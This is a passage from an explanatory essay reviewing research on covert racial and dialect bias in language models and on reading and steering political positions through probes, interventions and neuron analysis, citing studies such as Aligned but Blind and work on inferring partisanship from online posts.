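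The gap between overt and covert attitudes therefore persists in models released after 2023, although none of these studies covers GPT-6 or other models of its generation. The evidence is strongest for dialect. For word associations, results now vary widely with the developer and the settings.

### What the gap could mean

Hofmann and colleagues interpret their results as showing that post-training hides older associations without removing them. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this account, but the table also contains evidence against it. In RoBERTa and T5, the overt adjectives were mostly favourable and the covert ones entirely negative. Neither model was trained on human feedback, so that kind of post-training can't have produced the gap.

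A model could instead have learned two norms for two situations. Many people avoid insulting a racial group by name but think less of somebody who writes "ain't", and text by such people would teach a model to do both. This would explain the results for RoBERTa and T5, although filtering may also have removed open insults from their training text. It would also explain why the models in Törnberg's study favoured a Black name but penalised the dialect when judging the same quality. If so, the model has absorbed an inconsistency that was already in the text, and its favourable answers are not a disguise for the unfavourable ones.

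Preference training may even teach the harsher norm. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored text in African American English lower, so a chatbot trained with those models would learn to avoid the dialect. When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in the side-by-side comparison, the gap grew in two of the three models. This fits the idea of two norms less well, because a norm of politeness about race should have narrowed the gap. But naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race, and the label may just have drawn attention to the grammar.

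A more basic problem is that the word association test may measure how words are used and nothing about groups of people. "Black" is also a colour, and English has many phrases in which the colour stands for something bad. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this on Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked each version to agree or disagree with a stereotype in some prompts, and to pair "black" and "white" with good and bad things in others.

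| Test | Base model | Finished model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stereotype about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the bad thing | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training therefore made the pairings more biased, which would not have happened if it had only hidden an existing bias. When the researchers made clear that the words were colours, the finished model's figure hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. The finished model seems to have treated "black" as a colour in the word lists, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes did not apply.

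The word "black" is ambiguous, which casts doubt on GPT-4's perfect score for pairing it with unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues also found a smaller bias for African names than for "black". The objection doesn't affect the dialect studies, which contain no similarly ambiguous word, or the pairing of women's names with humanities.

Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". The models also rated such words as neutral, yet paired them with good or bad words depending on the words they usually appear near. Reasoning did not reduce this effect in any model. It seems to correct only the associations that post-training has marked as prejudice, which suggests that the others remain.

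A model's word association has little practical importance if it appears only in word lists, but one that changes who gets a job works like an attitude, whatever produced it. By that standard, the dialect results are the best evidence that a model can describe a group favourably and still have absorbed an unfavourable view of it.

### Reading political positions inside a model

Studies of a model's internal activity can test such explanations more directly. If researchers can download a model, they can record the numbers that represent each token as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read something from them:

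probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b

The h values are the recorded numbers, and researchers adjust the w values and b until the scores match labels they already know, such as how conservative a politician is. They then test the probe on examples not used to fit it. In an invented model with only two numbers, the activity might be (3, 1) and (4, 2) when it writes as two conservatives, and (1, 2) and (0, 1) when it writes as two liberals. Only the first number separates the two groups, so the probe would put nearly all its weight on that number. The weights define a direction, and moving the activity along it makes the probe's score more conservative.

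Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the attention heads of three open models, including Llama 2 7B. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Perspectives in American politics formed linear directions in the heads' activity, and the activity for similar perspectives lay closer together. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that ideology in a model is more than a surface pattern in its text.

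That interpretation is reasonable, but it does not mean that the model has an ideology. A model must distinguish liberal from conservative perspectives internally to write convincingly from either, just as an actor can play both a liberal and a conservative regardless of the actor's own politics.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal activity while it is answering, usually by adding a multiple of the probe's direction, and check whether the answer changes. They should repeat the test with a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an answer. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used this method to test whether directions that predict how liberal or conservative members of Congress are also affect a model's behaviour in other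 political tasks. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that a simple change to internal activity reliably moved models' answers towards other ideological positions in several languages.

Sun and colleagues used a similar intervention to test their explanation of the word lists. They recorded the activity of Llama 3 8B for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then inserted it while the model was pairing words. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. As their explanation predicts, making the model process the words as racial terms reduced the bias, though much of it remained.

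A single left-right direction can mix several things. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn of this in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) and use several political dimensions instead. If most of the conservative examples are about taxes and most of the liberal ones are about minority rights, a probe could score well by detecting the topic rather than the ideology.

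Another approach is to examine individual neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a model's activity. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how fine-tuning a model on one political topic can shift its answers on others. For each of six topics, the researchers fine-tuned one version of a model to lean left and another to lean right, then looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. They call a neuron general if it stands out for all six topics and topic-specific if it stands out for only one.

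The researchers freeze the general neurons during fine-tuning to limit how far a shift on one subject spreads to others. This also tests whether those neurons help cause the spread, since freezing them would then make the shift on other subjects smaller. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a natural comparison, because restricting any part of a model can weaken what it learns. General neurons would give a physical basis to the idea that a model stores views that occur together as one pattern. But they could also respond to something simpler that the left-leaning or right-leaning answers share on every subject, such as a more indignant tone.

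### Knowing a framing and adopting it

A model has to learn which words each political side uses, because this helps it predict text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this knowledge in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models posts by 3,511 users of a debating site who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 Reddit users active in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and asked them to guess whether each writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats.

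The researchers report F1, an accuracy measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored only 0.65 on the debating site and 0.62 on Reddit. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person, using only posts outside the politics category, it scored 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. On explicitly political posts, the scores were 0.75 and 0.83.

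GPT-4o was most confident about posts containing politically charged words, including cultural references such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Some of the most informative terms, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common on both sides, so GPT-4o must also have used context. However, Reddit users who are popular in a partisan forum are probably easier to classify than most people, and the posts may have been in the models' training data.

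None of this shows that GPT-4o writes like either party. In a hypothetical example, two models can both identify which side says "undocumented" and which says "illegal" 90% of the time. When asked for a neutral news report, one writes "undocumented" in 95% of cases, while the other uses each word half the time. Both know the framing equally well, but only the first has adopted it. Neither a recognition test alone nor a probe trained on texts from both sides could distinguish them.

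A probe could help show whether a model has absorbed a political framing if researchers recorded where the model's activity lies on the political direction when the prompt requests no perspective, and compared the base model with the finished one. They would still need a reference point, as in an audit. They would also have to check that moving the activity along this direction changes the model's ordinary wording, because otherwise readers would not encounter the framing.

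A model can also show a bias that it does not identify when asked. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers to their tests, it largely failed to detect the stereotypes in them. Törnberg notes that models rarely acknowledge such biases when asked to justify their ratings.
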